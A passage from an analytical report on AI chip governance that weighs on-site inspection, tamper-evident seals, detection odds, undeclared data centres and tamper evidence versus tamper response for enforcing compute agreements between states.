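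Small violations are harder to deter. A thief who wants model weights may need to open only one chip, and a 0.3% chance of detection would not stop them. If the theft were worth $100 million, the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the thief stood to lose more than $33 billion. At a 95% chance of detection, a loss of about $105 million would be enough.

The chance of detecting altered chips depends more on their share of the fleet than on their number. If 1,000 altered chips were scattered across a national fleet of ten million, inspecting 300 chips would have only a 3% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 inspections, or 300 at each of 100 sites.

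The cost of an inspection depends on what it involves. Checking a seal takes minutes, but if inspectors had to destroy chips to examine their circuits, checking 300 B300s would cost $24 million, or 0.3% of the value of the 100,000 on site. That might be acceptable once a year under a treaty, but hardly every month. Destructive checks could also miss tampering, since a large chip can make it harder to detect as well as harder to carry out.

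### Where inspection fails

Inspectors cannot tell from a damaged seal who damaged it. If 1% of untouched seals looked suspicious, 300 inspections of an honest owner would produce at least one alarm 95% of the time, the same rate as for an owner who had altered 1,000 chips. Cankaya warns that cheaters could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, but that an agreement that treated every fault as a violation would soon collapse. He suggests first testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate each alarm until it is attributed to either error or malice.

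**Missing chips.** Inspectors can examine only what the owner shows them. Petrie and Aarne expect that a cheating company might report a small number of altered devices as lost. At the annual failure rate of about 5% estimated earlier, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace 5,000 a year, and an owner could claim that 1,000 altered chips were among them. Inspectors should require owners to hand over failed chips and count missing chips as suspicious.

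Researchers have reportedly defeated some of the seals used during the Cold War. Petrie and Aarne argue that it would probably be difficult to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's accelerators, and that inspectors could combine several kinds of seal with round-the-clock cameras. Cankaya thinks seals alone may never give full assurance against a highly capable attacker. He would add sensors or even guards from diverse backgrounds, and record everyone who enters the building and which devices they touch.

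Inspectors need permission to enter a site. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model, relies on the consent of the countries it inspects. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating harder through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor precedent, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

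**Undeclared sites.** Inspectors never see smuggled accelerators, of which there are probably hundreds of thousands. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objected that a government and its companies could build data centres without the other side knowing. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it out of the proposal, saying the solutions were more political than technical. Ansari says infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. However, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

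### Is evidence enough?

A tamper-evident accelerator only leaves traces of tampering for an inspector to find, while a tamper-responsive one also erases its keys or disables itself. Researchers disagree more about which one governments should require than about which is stronger.

The case for tamper evidence is that it suits the attackers governance schemes are most likely to face. Ansari argues for the IAEA's standard, under which a country that attacks its own chips should leave evidence for inspectors to find later. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough wherever occasional inspections are possible. Tamper evidence also avoids the risk that a false alarm destroys an $80,000 chip, and engineers could probably provide it sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years, with a design ready to deploy in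 one to three years.

One argument for tamper response is that some attackers don't care about leaving evidence. Petrie and Aarne argue that a promise about future use is credible only if the owner cannot later escape it by physically disabling the lock. A state that expels the inspectors has already revealed its intentions, so a broken seal adds no information. Evidence also comes too late when weights are stolen, because the thief keeps the copy, and nobody will check the seals on a smuggled chip.

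Expiring licences could close some of this gap. If a state expelled the inspectors and the authority stopped issuing weekly licences, unaltered accelerators would stop within about a week. The state would then have to open them. With 100 machines each taking eight hours per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 33 days, which would give other governments some time to react. The delay could disappear if the state had already found a flaw that worked on every chip. Tamper response would lengthen the delay by ruining some chips, although Petrie and Aarne doubt that even the best current enclosures would hold against a nation state.

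Tamper evidence therefore seems the right standard for rules that depend on reports from companies or treaty partners who admit inspectors. Requiring tamper response there would delay a useful system to stop an attacker it does not need to stop. But an operating licence that has to work in a country without inspectors needs tamper response.

Petrie and Aarne give stronger physical protection a lower priority in their research plan, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. That may be too hopeful, since an enclosure designed to stop thieves would probably still give the owner's technicians access.
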